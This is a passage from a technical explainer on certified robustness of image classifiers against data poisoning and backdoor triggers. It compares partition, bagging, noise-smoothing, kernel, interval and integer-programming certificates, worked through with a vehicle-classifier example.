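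Bagging also takes more computing than DPA. Training 1,000 models on 500 photographs each means processing the equivalent of the full dataset ten times, while DPA processes it once. Every new photograph must then pass through all 1,000 models. Rose and Oprea, who trained 10,000 base models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, list the computing required among the limitations of their method.

### One poisoned training set for all inputs

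Certified accuracy counts each input's certificate separately, as if the attacker could poison a new training set for each input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many answers a single poisoned training set can change.

They illustrate the difference with three base models and three test pictures. Each model is wrong about a different picture, so every vote is two to one for the right answer. An attacker who can take over one model can overturn any single vote by choosing a model that was right about that picture, so none of the three pictures has a certificate. But each model was already wrong about one picture, so taking it over leaves that vote at two to one, and at least one of the three correct answers always survives.

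For larger cases, Chen and colleagues write the attack as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

1. Each training sample gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters the sample and 0 if not. The variables may add up to no more than the attacker's budget.
2. A base model counts as corrupted if its subsample contains any altered sample.
3. For each test input, the winner loses the votes of all the corrupted models, and a rival gains them.
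4. The solver searches for the set of altered samples that changes the most answers.

If the worst attack changes 2,000 of 10,000 answers, the collective certificate is 8,000. The certificate has no confidence level because the program uses the actual subsamples and votes. Training must be reproducible, as in DPA.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test inputs into groups, solve each group separately and add up the changed answers. This calculation assumes the attacker can pick a new poisoned set for each group, so it may overstate the damage but never understates it. With one input per group, the result is the same as counting per-input certificates. Larger groups give better certificates as long as the solver has time to finish.

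A collective certificate helps predict overall accuracy under attack, but it does not show which answers are safe. An analyst looking at one photograph still needs the certificate for that photograph. The collective certificate allows for 2,000 changed answers, and an attacker who cares only about rocket launchers might be able to change the answer for every launcher within that limit. The guarantee also covers only the photographs included in the calculation, so it must be recalculated for photographs that arrive later.

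*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies the same idea to flipped labels. The attacker must choose one set of flipped labels for all the test points, and the program includes the model's training.

### Hash bagging

The integer program exposes a weakness in random subsampling. Some training samples appear in many more subsamples than others, and an attacker who knows which samples were drawn can target them. Chen and colleagues tested 50 base models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training pictures of clothing, with 2% of the pictures in each subsample. A picture appears in one subsample on average, but chance puts about thirty pictures in six or more. Five well-chosen pictures can reach more than half of the models, and an attacker who controls half the votes could change any answer.

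Hash bagging assigns samples to subsamples with hash functions instead of random draws. With 50,000 photographs and 500 per model, one hash function divides the data into 100 partitions, as in DPA. An engineer who wants 300 models uses three hash functions, each dividing the data differently. An inserted photograph can affect at most one model under each function, or three of the 300. The integer program also becomes much smaller, because its variables can represent corrupted models instead of altered samples.

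Chen and colleagues found in tests that hash bagging was about as accurate as random subsampling. The table shows how many of 10,000 test answers they could guarantee with 50 base models. Inserting or deleting a training example uses one unit of the attacker's budget, and altering one uses two.

| Dataset | Budget | Random subsamples, collective | Hash bagging, per input | Hash bagging, collective |
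|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0 | 9,307 | 9,472 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0 | 8,671 | 8,887 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0 | 7,268 | 7,854 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0 | 5,320 | 5,912 |

Most of the improvement comes from the hashing, and the collective calculation adds another 165 to 592 answers. These totals include wrong answers that the attacker cannot change. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of five, the classifier labeled 6,996 pictures correctly without an attack, and the collective certificate guaranteed that at least 6,147 of those labels would stay correct.

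Hash bagging lets the engineer choose the number of models and the size of their subsamples separately, but this did not produce larger certificates. Robustness peaked when the subsamples together were as large as the dataset, at which point hash bagging is the same as DPA. Beyond that, each inserted sample reached more than one model, and robustness declined slightly.

Chen and colleagues' tables do not always support their ranking of Jia and colleagues' certificates below their own. For the 50 random subsamples of Fashion-MNIST and a budget of five, Jia and colleagues' method certified 6,633 answers where the integer program certified none. The two results are compatible because they describe different ensembles. Jia and colleagues certify the ideal vote over all possible subsamples, in which no picture appears more often than another, whereas the integer program certifies the 50 actual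 models against an attacker who knows which pictures each one learned from. A buyer who relies on Jia and colleagues' certificate should therefore make sure the supplier cannot learn or predict the draw before delivering the data.

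## Larger certificates from overlapping partitions, run-off votes and knowledge of the learner

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned photograph reaches a base model that was voting for the winner and gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. Engineers can prove larger certificates from the same photographs if they check which models a poisoned photograph could reach, use more information from each model's output, or calculate how much tampering each model can withstand.

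### Overlapping partitions

Wang and colleagues relax the first assumption with Finite Aggregation, which trains several base models on each photograph. The engineer chooses two numbers, *k* and *d*. Each model learns from 1/*k* of the data, as in DPA, and *d* models learn from each photograph.

1. A hash function splits the photographs into *k* × *d* small buckets.
2. A fixed rule sends each bucket to *d* of the *k* × *d* base models, so that every model receives *d* buckets.
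3. The base models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

With *k* = 50 and *d* = 16, there are 800 buckets and 800 models. Each model learns from a fiftieth of the data, so it is about as accurate as a DPA model with 50 partitions. One poisoned photograph can reach 16 of the 800 models, which is also a fiftieth of the votes. The advantage is that the engineer can look up how the 16 models that share a bucket actually voted.

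Suppose an attacker wants "tank" to overtake "rocket launcher". At worst, a poisoned photograph makes every model that uses its bucket vote "tank". That narrows the margin by two votes for each model that had voted "rocket launcher", by one for each that had voted "truck" or "car", and by nothing for each that had already voted "tank". The total is the most harm that poison in this bucket can do. To certify *r* poisoned photographs, the engineer adds up the harm from the *r* worst buckets and checks that "rocket launcher" still beats "tank". The engineer finds the largest *r* that passes this check for each rival class and certifies the smallest of these numbers.

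Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a picture of a cat. Six DPA models cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". A single poisoned sample can turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote and produce a tie at two each. In the Finite Aggregation version, twelve models vote in the same proportions, six for "cat" and two for each of the others, and each bucket feeds two models that happen to disagree. One poisoned sample can then take only one vote from "cat", so "cat" still wins five to four even if the sample adds two votes to "dog".

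In experiments with *d* = 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy above DPA's by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, a set of photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. The improvement for any one picture was small, however. With *k* = 50 on CIFAR-10, 38% of the test pictures got a larger certificate, by an average of 1.2 poisoned samples. Finite Aggregation also requires training and running 32 times as many models as DPA.

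### Why the gain fades

Finite Aggregation benefits from models that already vote against the winning class, because an attacker who corrupts them reduces the winner's lead by less. Few models vote against the winner on a photograph that can withstand many poisoned samples, since the vote must be close to unanimous.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the buckets. Let *g* be the winner's lead over the rival as a share of all votes. The worst-case harm, averaged over all buckets, is (1 + *g*)/2 times what DPA assumes. The certificate must allow for the worst buckets, which are at least as harmful as the average, so it cannot exceed *k* × *g*/(1 + *g*). DPA's certificate is about *k* × *g*/2. The table compares the two for *k* = 50, ignoring ties.

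| Winner's lead (*g*) | DPA certificate | Most that Finite Aggregation could certify |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 8 |
| 50% | 12 | 16 |
| 80% | 20 | 22 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 |

Overlap also makes the calculation less precise as the attack grows. If two poisoned buckets feed the same model, the bound counts the damage to that model twice. This happens more often as the attacker poisons more buckets.

On MNIST with *k* = 1,200, the gain from *d* = 32 was 3.1 points at 300 poisoned samples, but at 500, Finite Aggregation certified 31.1% of the test images and DPA 32.4%. The bucket bound is never worse than DPA's for the same set of votes, so the loss must come from different votes, because the two methods train different base models. On GTSRB with *k* = 50, by contrast, Finite Aggregation gained 3.3 points at 24 poisoned samples, which is almost the maximum number that 50 partitions allow. Wang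 and colleagues attribute this gain to ties being rarer when more models vote.

### A run-off between the top two classes

In a plain vote, a model that chooses neither of the two leading classes adds nothing to the gap between them. *Run-Off Election* uses these models by adding a second round. Each base model is a neural network that gives every class a score. In the first round, each model votes for the class it scores highest, and the two classes with the most votes go through. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. The method changes only how the votes are counted, so the engineer does not have to train anything new.

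In the paper's example, seven base models classify a picture of a cat. Suppose three vote "cat", two "dog", one "deer" and one "bird". In a plain vote, an attacker needs only one poisoned sample to move a vote from "cat" to "dog", which then wins three to two. With a run-off, "dog" still leads the first round three to two, but "cat" goes through in second place. If the "deer" and "bird" models both score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off four to three. The attacker therefore needs at least two poisoned samples, assuming "cat" would also comfortably beat "deer" or "bird" head to head.

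A run-off gives the attacker more ways to interfere, and the certificate has to cover all of them. In the DPA example, the launcher photograph received 36 votes for "rocket launcher", 9 for "tank" and 5 for "truck". If the other 14 models all have "rocket launcher" as their second choice, it wins the run-off against "tank" by 41 votes to 9. As before, ties go to the class that comes first in the order tank, rocket launcher, truck, car.

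| How the attacker could win | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|
| "Tank" draws level with "rocket launcher" in the run-off, at 25 votes each, and wins the tie | 16 |
| "Tank" and "truck" both overtake "rocket launcher" in the first round and eliminate it | 20 |
| "Truck" overtakes "tank" in the first round, then beats "rocket launcher" in the run-off | 21 |

To eliminate "rocket launcher" in the first round, the attacker must split the poisoned samples between two rivals. Each vote that moves from "rocket launcher" to "tank" narrows the lead over "tank" by two but the lead over "truck" by only one. A computer finds the split that needs the fewest poisoned samples by solving the problem for small leads first and then for larger ones. For the last route, the attacker needs 3 poisoned samples for "truck" to overtake "tank" and 21 for it to win the run-off. The same samples can do both, so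 the attacker needs 21 in total.

An attacker needs at least 16 poisoned samples to change the prediction. With 15, "rocket launcher" would still win the run-off by 26 to 24, so the certificate is 15. A plain vote gives a certificate of 13.

A run-off can also make a certificate smaller, because the attacker may want to take votes away from the runner-up so that the winner faces an opponent that would pick up more votes in the run-off. Suppose instead that all nine "tank" models prefer "truck" to "rocket launcher". An attacker can then switch 12 "rocket launcher" models to "truck", which brings "truck" into the run-off, where it wins by 26 to 24. The certificate is only 11, two less than with a plain vote.

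### What the run-off adds, and what it costs

The run-off helps on average. When added to Finite Aggregation, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 250 for four different numbers of poisoned samples. DPA's ordinary accuracy in this setting is 56%.

| Method | Relative training cost | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
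|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 9.3% |
| DPA with run-off | 1 | 46.1% | 37.9% | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, *d* = 16 | 16 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, *d* = 16 | 16 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% | 14.6% |
| DPA*, *d* = 16 | 16 | 45.5% | 36.4% | 21.9% | 11.8% |
| DPA* with run-off, *d* = 16 | 16 | 46.9% | 39.5% | 25.5% | 15.0% |

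Training the models for DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation. The faster method still certified more pictures against 20 or more poisoned samples. The run-off does lower ordinary accuracy slightly, because it lets models that are wrong about the picture influence the result. For an engineer who already uses DPA, adding the run-off seems an easy improvement.

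DPA*, which an anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested, instead uses the extra computing to train *d* networks on each partition, with the same photographs but different random seeds. The engineer averages their scores, and each group of networks casts one vote. A poisoned photograph can still change only one vote, so the DPA certificate applies as before. Averaging reduces the random variation between training runs, so the groups make fewer mistakes and agree more often.

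The paper's largest gain is also its least convincing. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, DPA* with a run-off certified 47.6% of the test pictures against 20 poisoned samples, nearly 28 points more than Finite Aggregation. Almost all of this gain came from DPA*, which reached 47.0% without the run-off. But DPA* reached only 26.0% with *d* = 16, and in every other setting the paper reports, doubling *d* from 8 to 16 or from 16 to 32 changed the result by less than one point. The paper does not explain the jump, so someone should reproduce it before a buyer relies on it.

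### How many flipped labels does a base model need?

Finite Aggregation and the run-off still assume that one poisoned sample is enough to control a base model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop this assumption for label flipping. For each base model and class, they calculate the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip in the model's partition to make it vote for that class.

To change a model's vote, the attacker must flip a certain number of labels. Changing a vote from "rocket launcher" to "tank" narrows the margin by two, while changing one from "truck" to "tank" or from "rocket launcher" to "truck" narrows it by one. The attacker wants to close the margin with the fewest flipped labels. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of models.

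Suppose that changing each vote on the launcher photograph requires flipping four labels. "Tank" needs 14 changed votes to win, so the attacker must flip 56 labels, and the certificate covers 55. A certificate based only on counting votes would cover 13.

The hard part is calculating how many labels an attacker must flip to change a network's vote. Flipping one label alters the network's weights at the first training step that uses it, and therefore at every later step. Retraining the network for every possible combination of flipped labels would give the answer, but there are far too many combinations.

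The neural tangent kernel offers a way to avoid the retraining. For each pair of pictures, it gives a number that measures how much a small training step on one picture would change the network's output on the other. Formally, this number is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights, averaged over the random starting weights. The wider a network's layers are, the more closely these numbers predict the result of training. At infinite width, the trained network gives the same answers as a kernel method, an older kind of classifier that compares a new input with every training sample.

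Mohgaonkar and colleagues use two kernel methods, the support vector machine and kernel regression. The support vector machine has a setting that controls how hard it tries to fit individual labels. They prove that if this setting is low enough, every training picture gets the same weight in the solution, whatever the labels are. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the answer for an input *x* is then the sign of

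*y*₁*Q*(*x*₁, *x*) + *y*₂*Q*(*x*₂, *x*) + … + *y*ₙ*Q*(*x*ₙ, *x*)

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of training picture *x*ᵢ, and *Q* is the kernel. Each training picture in effect adds a weighted vote, and flipping its label reverses that vote.

Suppose six training pictures contribute 5, 4, 4, 1, −1 and −2, for a total of 11. Flipping the label behind the 5 lowers the total to 1, which is still positive, so the answer doesn't change. Also flipping one of the 4s lowers it to −7 and changes the answer. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the largest contributions first, so the smallest successful attack takes two flips and the certificate is exactly one flip. Kernel regression works the same way, but with different weights that depend on the images and not on the labels.

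With more than two classes, finding the least poisoning that forces a model to vote for a particular class is NP-hard. For the partition vote, Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use a lower bound on this minimum, which keeps the certificate valid. They also calculate an upper bound from a successful attack, and the two bounds give nearly the same ensemble certificates. For a single model without a vote, where an attack succeeds if it changes the prediction to any other class, the calculation is exact and fast.

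### Few partitions can be enough

These certificates undercut the usual advice to use many partitions. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with only 10 partitions had a median certificate of 219 flipped labels, while one with 1,000 partitions had a median of 173. Counting votes alone, 10 partitions could never certify more than 5 flips. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. (These medians cover only the test pictures that the model classified correctly, so they are higher than a median over all test pictures would be.)

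The result depends on the learner. Both ensembles used kernel regression with strong regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting individual labels too closely. With weak regularization on CIFAR-10, a few flipped labels could change a base model's vote even in a large partition, and the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. Partitioning protects a learner that is sensitive to a few labels, but a robust learner's predictions already depend on many labels, and splitting the data leaves each base model with fewer of them.

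Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, such a model had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total, whereas a plain vote of 1,000 partitions cannot certify any prediction beyond 500 flips. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a single model kept nearly 80% certified accuracy at a number of flips where the best partition ensemble's certified accuracy was zero.

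These figures should not be read as certificates for an ordinary vehicle classifier. The method covers only flipped labels, so the images and the pretrained network that turns them into features must both be clean. The CIFAR-10 model was also very simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. It could separate classes only with flat boundaries in the feature space, so most of its ability to tell them apart came from the pretrained network.

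The certificates are exact only at infinite width. A real network's output differs from the kernel method's by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of the width, and the bound on this difference holds only with high probability. An engineer could avoid the problem by delivering the kernel method itself as the classifier, but certification would still be slow compared with counting votes. On CIFAR-10 it took about 5 seconds per picture with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500.

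### Interval bounds on one training run

Certificates for a single model let the contractor deliver one ordinary network instead of hundreds. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify networks of finite width by following the training run step by step. Their method covers both altered images and flipped labels.

For every weight in the network, the method keeps an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached under the allowed tampering.

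1. Before training, each interval is a single point, because the attacker cannot change the starting weights.
2. At each step, the method bounds how far each training sample could push each weight, given the current intervals and any tampering with that sample.
3. It assumes that the attacker poisoned the samples that could do the most harm, up to the limit, and widens the intervals to match.
4. After training, it calculates the range of scores that an input could get from any weights inside the intervals. If the winner's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the answer has a certificate.

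The procedure usually takes less than twice as long as normal training. If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, the engineer must also cap how far any one sample can move the weights, or the intervals would have no limit.

The intervals quickly become too wide because the method picks the most harmful samples separately for each weight, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. It also assumes that every weight takes its worst value at once. The excess width builds up with each training step and grows with the depth and width of the network. Classifiers with many classes do worse than those with two. To get useful certificates, engineers often have to train in larger batches or for fewer passes through the data than usual.

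The tests were correspondingly small. One used a network with 50 hidden units to predict household electricity use. Another used MNIST with each picture reduced to 32 numbers, where the method never did better than DPA with 3,000 models. For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues certified only the last part of training. They retrained the final layers of PilotNet, which steers a car from camera images, on video with difficult lighting and kept the earlier layers fixed.

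They did the same with a small network that sorts retinal scans into normal and abnormal. They first trained it without one rare disease, then added scans of that disease from a source that might be poisoned. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, 3,000 of them showing the new disease. With about 600 flipped labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before it was trained on any of the new scans. A contractor would face a similar situation when using photographs from a doubtful source to add a new launcher to a classifier that the buyer already trusts.

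The limit on tampering applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. A certificate for 100 poisoned samples per batch therefore covers any attack with up to 100 in total, and it covers a larger attack only if no batch contains more than 100.

Interval bounds can also be combined with a partition vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used them to calculate how much poisoning it would take to change each vote of finite-width linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was much higher than with vote counting alone, but the calculation was so slow that they tried only a few partitions.

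### The whole training run as one equation system

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness of interval bounds by treating the attack, the training and the test as a single optimization problem. The Alan Turing Institute's defence and security programme, which partners with the UK government, supported the research.

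As in the integer program for bagging, a variable for each training sample indicates whether the attacker tampers with it. Other variables hold the sample's altered content and label. Every weight has a separate variable for each training step, and equations link each step to the next exactly as training does. The objective is to maximize the damage, such as the number of wrong answers on a test set.

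The solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the bound, that attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible damage.

So far this works only for tiny problems. Every model in the experiments was a single linear layer, and the training sets had 80, 100 and 320 samples. On the 100-sample set of artificial points in two classes, the solver could prove within its one-hour limit that it had found the worst attack only with five or fewer flipped labels. Interval bounds certified no correct answers on these datasets.

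An exact certificate of this kind applies to one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of samples. Each poisoned sample must replace the original in the same batch, so the threat model excludes an attacker who inserts a photograph and shifts all the later ones. The interval method makes the same assumption.

Sosnin and colleagues present the program as a way to study attacks and to find where certificates that need less computation lose precision. In a regression test on the 320 samples from diabetes patients, it found the best way to alter 50 labels slightly to keep training from settling down, and the training error swung up and down instead of falling steadily.

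## Certificates against triggers in the input

A vote certificate applies to one input, which can be a photograph containing a trigger. Suppose an ensemble answers "truck" for a photograph of a launcher with a panel on its roof, with a certified poisoning size of nine. An ensemble trained on any clean dataset within nine insertions or deletions of the training set would have given the same answer for that photograph. The certificate therefore rules out nine or fewer poisoned photographs as the cause of the mistake, but the panel may fool a clean ensemble too.

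### Vote certificates on triggered photographs

Voting protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on models trained without poisoned data, as Wang and Feizi point out. A small red square would probably fail, since clean training data doesn't link it to any class. A tarpaulin over the launch tubes may work even on clean models, and the tennis balls and antlers that Khaddaj and colleagues found in untampered datasets do. If the tarpaulin leads 40 of 50 clean base models to vote "truck", with 8 votes for "rocket launcher" and 2 for "tank", the wrong answer gets a valid certificate of 15.

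Certificates for ordinary photographs provide no information about triggered ones, because a backdoor leaves the votes on ordinary photographs unchanged. Suppose an attacker inserts pictures of launchers with roof panels, labeled "truck". Each picture falls in a different partition and changes one vote from "rocket launcher" to "truck", but only when a panel is visible. The table uses the launcher photograph from the DPA example, whose 50 votes split 36, 9 and 5.

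| Poisoned photographs inserted | Certified size without the panel | Votes for launcher, tank, truck with the panel | Answer with the panel | Certified size with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 36, 9, 5 | rocket launcher | 13 |
| 12 | 13 | 24, 9, 17 | rocket launcher | 3 |
| 20 | 13 | 16, 9, 25 | truck | 4 |

With 20 insertions, the backdoor works, but the certificate for the photograph without the panel is still 13. A test set of such photographs would give the same certified accuracy as before the attack. Only the last column shows a warning sign: the wrong answer has a certificate of 4, so a buyer who allows for 20 poisoned photographs would reject it.

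Levine and Feizi and the later voting papers measured certified accuracy on test images without triggers. A buyer can get protection against backdoors from these methods only by running every base model on each photograph the deployed system processes and checking each answer's certificate before acting on it.

### Noise on the whole training set

Randomized smoothing is another way to deal with triggers. The engineer adds random noise to the data many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, a noisy picture with the trigger looks almost the same as a noisy picture without it, so the trigger can change few of the answers. Researchers first used the method against attackers who alter only the input. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, extended it to the training set:

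1. Add Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind, to every pixel of every training picture. Repeat this with fresh noise to make 1,000 noisy copies of the training set.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Give each model one fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of its own weights, and add that pattern to every input it classifies.
4. Let the models vote.

The third step is included because the models were trained only on noisy images and do badly on clean ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this step raised certified accuracy against very small triggers from about 20% to about 80%.

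The certificate limits the total change to the training pictures. The size of a change to one picture is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and the same trigger in *r* pictures has a total size of √*r* times its size in one. The answer is certified if

√*r* × (size of the trigger) < (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a trigger that changes one pixel by 0.1 in up to 41 training pictures. It covers a change of 0.3 in up to four pictures, but it does not cover a trigger that turns a pixel from black to white, even in a single picture.

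Weber and colleagues tested RAB with triggers of size 0.1, on pictures that had fooled an ordinary backdoored model. RAB correctly classified and certified about 24% of them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette. Counting uncertified answers too, it was right on about 40% of the MNIST pictures, while a filter that clusters the model's internal activations reached about 60% but gave no guarantee. Training 1,000 models took little compute because they started from pretrained weights and learned from only 0.1% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data, about 50 or 60 pictures. It would take much more for a vehicle classifier with 50,000 photographs.

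RAB's guarantee does not cover a trigger that works on clean models because, like a vote certificate, it compares two answers to the same triggered input. It also covers changes to the pictures but not to their labels. If an attacker adds a panel to launcher photographs and relabels them "truck", the certificate compares the delivered dataset with one that lacks the panels but still has the false labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping remains a threat and leave a combined defense to later work.

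### Subsampling and random flips

In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) set the stricter goal that the poisoned ensemble's answer to the triggered input must match the clean ensemble's answer to the same input without the trigger. Such a certificate covers both the effect of the poisoned data and any effect the trigger has on its own.

BagFlip uses malware detection as one example. An attacker adds a line of code to harmless programs in the training set, so the detector learns to treat the line as a sign of safety. The attacker then puts the same line into a piece of malware. This changes only a few features of each program, and BagFlip's certificate limits the number of changed features instead of the total size of the change.

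For each base model, BagFlip draws a random subsample, as in plain bagging. It then changes each feature and label in the subsample to another value with a fixed probability, and does the same to the features of the input. Suppose the pictures are black and white and each pixel keeps its color 80% of the time. A pixel the attacker turned from white to black comes out black 80% of the time, compared with 20% if the attacker had left it alone, so a black pixel is only weak evidence of tampering, with odds of four to one. Ten altered pixels can raise the odds to 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one, so the protection fades quickly as triggers grow.

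The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, as the proof for bagging does, and needs these odds for every possible noisy dataset. There are far too many datasets to list, so Zhang and colleagues group together those with the same odds, which leaves few enough groups for a computer to handle. In their tests, BagFlip was more effective than earlier certified methods against backdoors, and at least as effective against poisoning without a trigger. They call RAB's certificates ineffective in practice, because noise over a whole high-dimensional training set hides very little.

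BagFlip treats a label as one more feature. As Rose and Oprea note, it can therefore handle relabeled samples only when labels and features have the same number of possible values. That excludes, for example, black-and-white images sorted into ten classes.

### Separate limits for data, labels and input

Rose and Oprea's October 2026 framework combines subsampling with a choice of noise types. The engineer can set separate limits on the number of altered training samples and on changes to their content, their labels and the input. BagFlip's certificates and Jia and colleagues' certificates for altered samples are special cases of this framework. The US Army Research Laboratory helped fund the work.

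Earlier methods needed a new proof for each combination of noise and attacker. Rose and Oprea replace these proofs with f-divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. An f-divergence is the average of *f*(*r*) over the second distribution, where *r* is the ratio of an outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, and *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Different choices of *f* give different measures. The simplest to interpret is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

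Here, the two distributions describe the noisy subsample and noisy input that a base model receives with and without the attack. If the total variation distance between them is 5%, the attack can change the probability of any event, such as a base model voting for "tank", by at most five percentage points. As with bagging, the attack cannot change the answer if the gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes is more than twice the total variation distance. This holds for any training algorithm.

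Rose and Oprea work through the case of Gaussian noise. The calculation has four steps when applied to the vehicle classifier, with 50,000 photographs, 500 per subsample and 28 altered photographs.

1. Find the chance that a subsample contains *s* altered photographs, for each *s* from zero up.
2. Compute the distance between the clean and attacked data in units of noise, √(*s* × *a*² + *b*²) / σ, where *a* is the largest change to a training photograph and *b* the largest change to the input.
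3. Convert the distance *d* into a total variation, which for Gaussian noise is 2Φ(*d*/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve.
4. Average the results, weighted by the chances from the first step.

The table uses noise twice as large as either change, so *a* = *b* = σ/2.

| Altered photographs in the subsample | Chance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 27.6% |
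| 2 | 3.0% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 38.3% |

The average is about 22%, so an answer needs a gap of about 44 percentage points to be certified. An answer with a gap of 50 points is certified against both 28 altered photographs and a trigger. Most of the 22% comes from the trigger, which is present in the input even when a subsample contains no altered photographs. Without a trigger, the average would be 5%. Plain bagging, which adds no noise, has an average of 24% for the same 28 photographs and cannot certify an answer against any change to the input.

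The calculation assumes that the labels are correct and that the noise leaves the gap at 50 points, which is optimistic if the noise is strong. Pixel noise does not hide a changed label, so a subsample with even one relabeled photograph would have to be treated as fully compromised unless the engineer also randomizes the labels. Rose and Oprea randomized them, keeping each label with 90% probability, but this improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes, since a sample has many pixels but only one label to learn from.

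Total variation gives too pessimistic a bound when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose 1% of the base models oppose the winner and the distance is one unit of noise. Under total variation, the opposition could grow by 38 points, to 39%. With Gaussian noise, however, an event with a 1% chance before the attack has at most a 9% chance after it. The hockey-stick divergences, a family of f-divergences, can give this tighter bound. For each number β, they measure how far an event's probability under one distribution can exceed β times its probability under the other. Checking every β gives the largest certificate provable from the vote shares and the exact divergences. Rose and Oprea use upper bounds on the divergences, so some of their certificates may be smaller than necessary.

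### Results on digits and small pictures

Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB on backdoors that leave the training labels correct. On MNIST-17, the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, their method's certified accuracy was over 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training pictures, or about 260. RAB certified almost nothing when the attacker could alter more than 0.5%.

The difference comes from subsampling. When 2% of the pictures are altered, a subsample of 100 contains two altered pictures on average, while RAB trains every model on all 260 altered pictures. If each alteration has size 1, the total change is about 1.4 in the typical subsample and 16 in the full set. RAB would need noise on the scale of the larger number, and no classifier could learn from pictures that noisy.

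Certificates at 2% still require the base models to nearly agree. With the stronger of the two noise levels tested, the winner needs about 95% of the votes under the hockey-stick calculation. Total variation would be 59% in this setting, so a calculation based on it could not certify even a unanimous vote.

On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, RAB's certified accuracy was 18.4% at the lowest poisoning rate and zero at the others, in a comparison that allows changes of size 0.5 to each altered picture and to the input. Rose and Oprea used subsamples of 1,000 pictures and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 0.75 to pixel values between 0 and 1. Votes among ten classes are seldom close to unanimous on such noisy pictures, and under their formula even a unanimous vote of the 1,000 models could certify an answer only if no more than about 0.35% of the pictures were altered with the weaker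 noise, or 0.9% with the stronger.

The method needed 1,000 to 10,000 base models even for such small images. Rose and Oprea also say they do not understand well how to divide the protection between subsampling and noise, so an engineer with a new dataset would have to find the balance by trial and error.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A randomized procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result, so nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's record was included. This also limits the influence of a poisoned record.

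The standard definition of differential privacy uses two numbers, ε and δ. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any training outcome on one is at most *e*^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. Suppose a training procedure satisfies this with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and 20% of its training runs produce a model that labels an input as something other than "rocket launcher". Each inserted or deleted record can multiply that share by at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.105. Nine such changes can raise it to at most 49%, while ten could raise it to 54%, so the majority for "rocket launcher" is certified against nine insertions or deletions.

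DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. At each training step, it picks a random batch of samples, limits how far each one can move the weights, and adds Gaussian noise to the update. Because the noise is part of the training procedure, the certificate holds whatever the content and labels of the poisoned samples. But to estimate the vote shares, the engineer has to repeat the whole training run many times.

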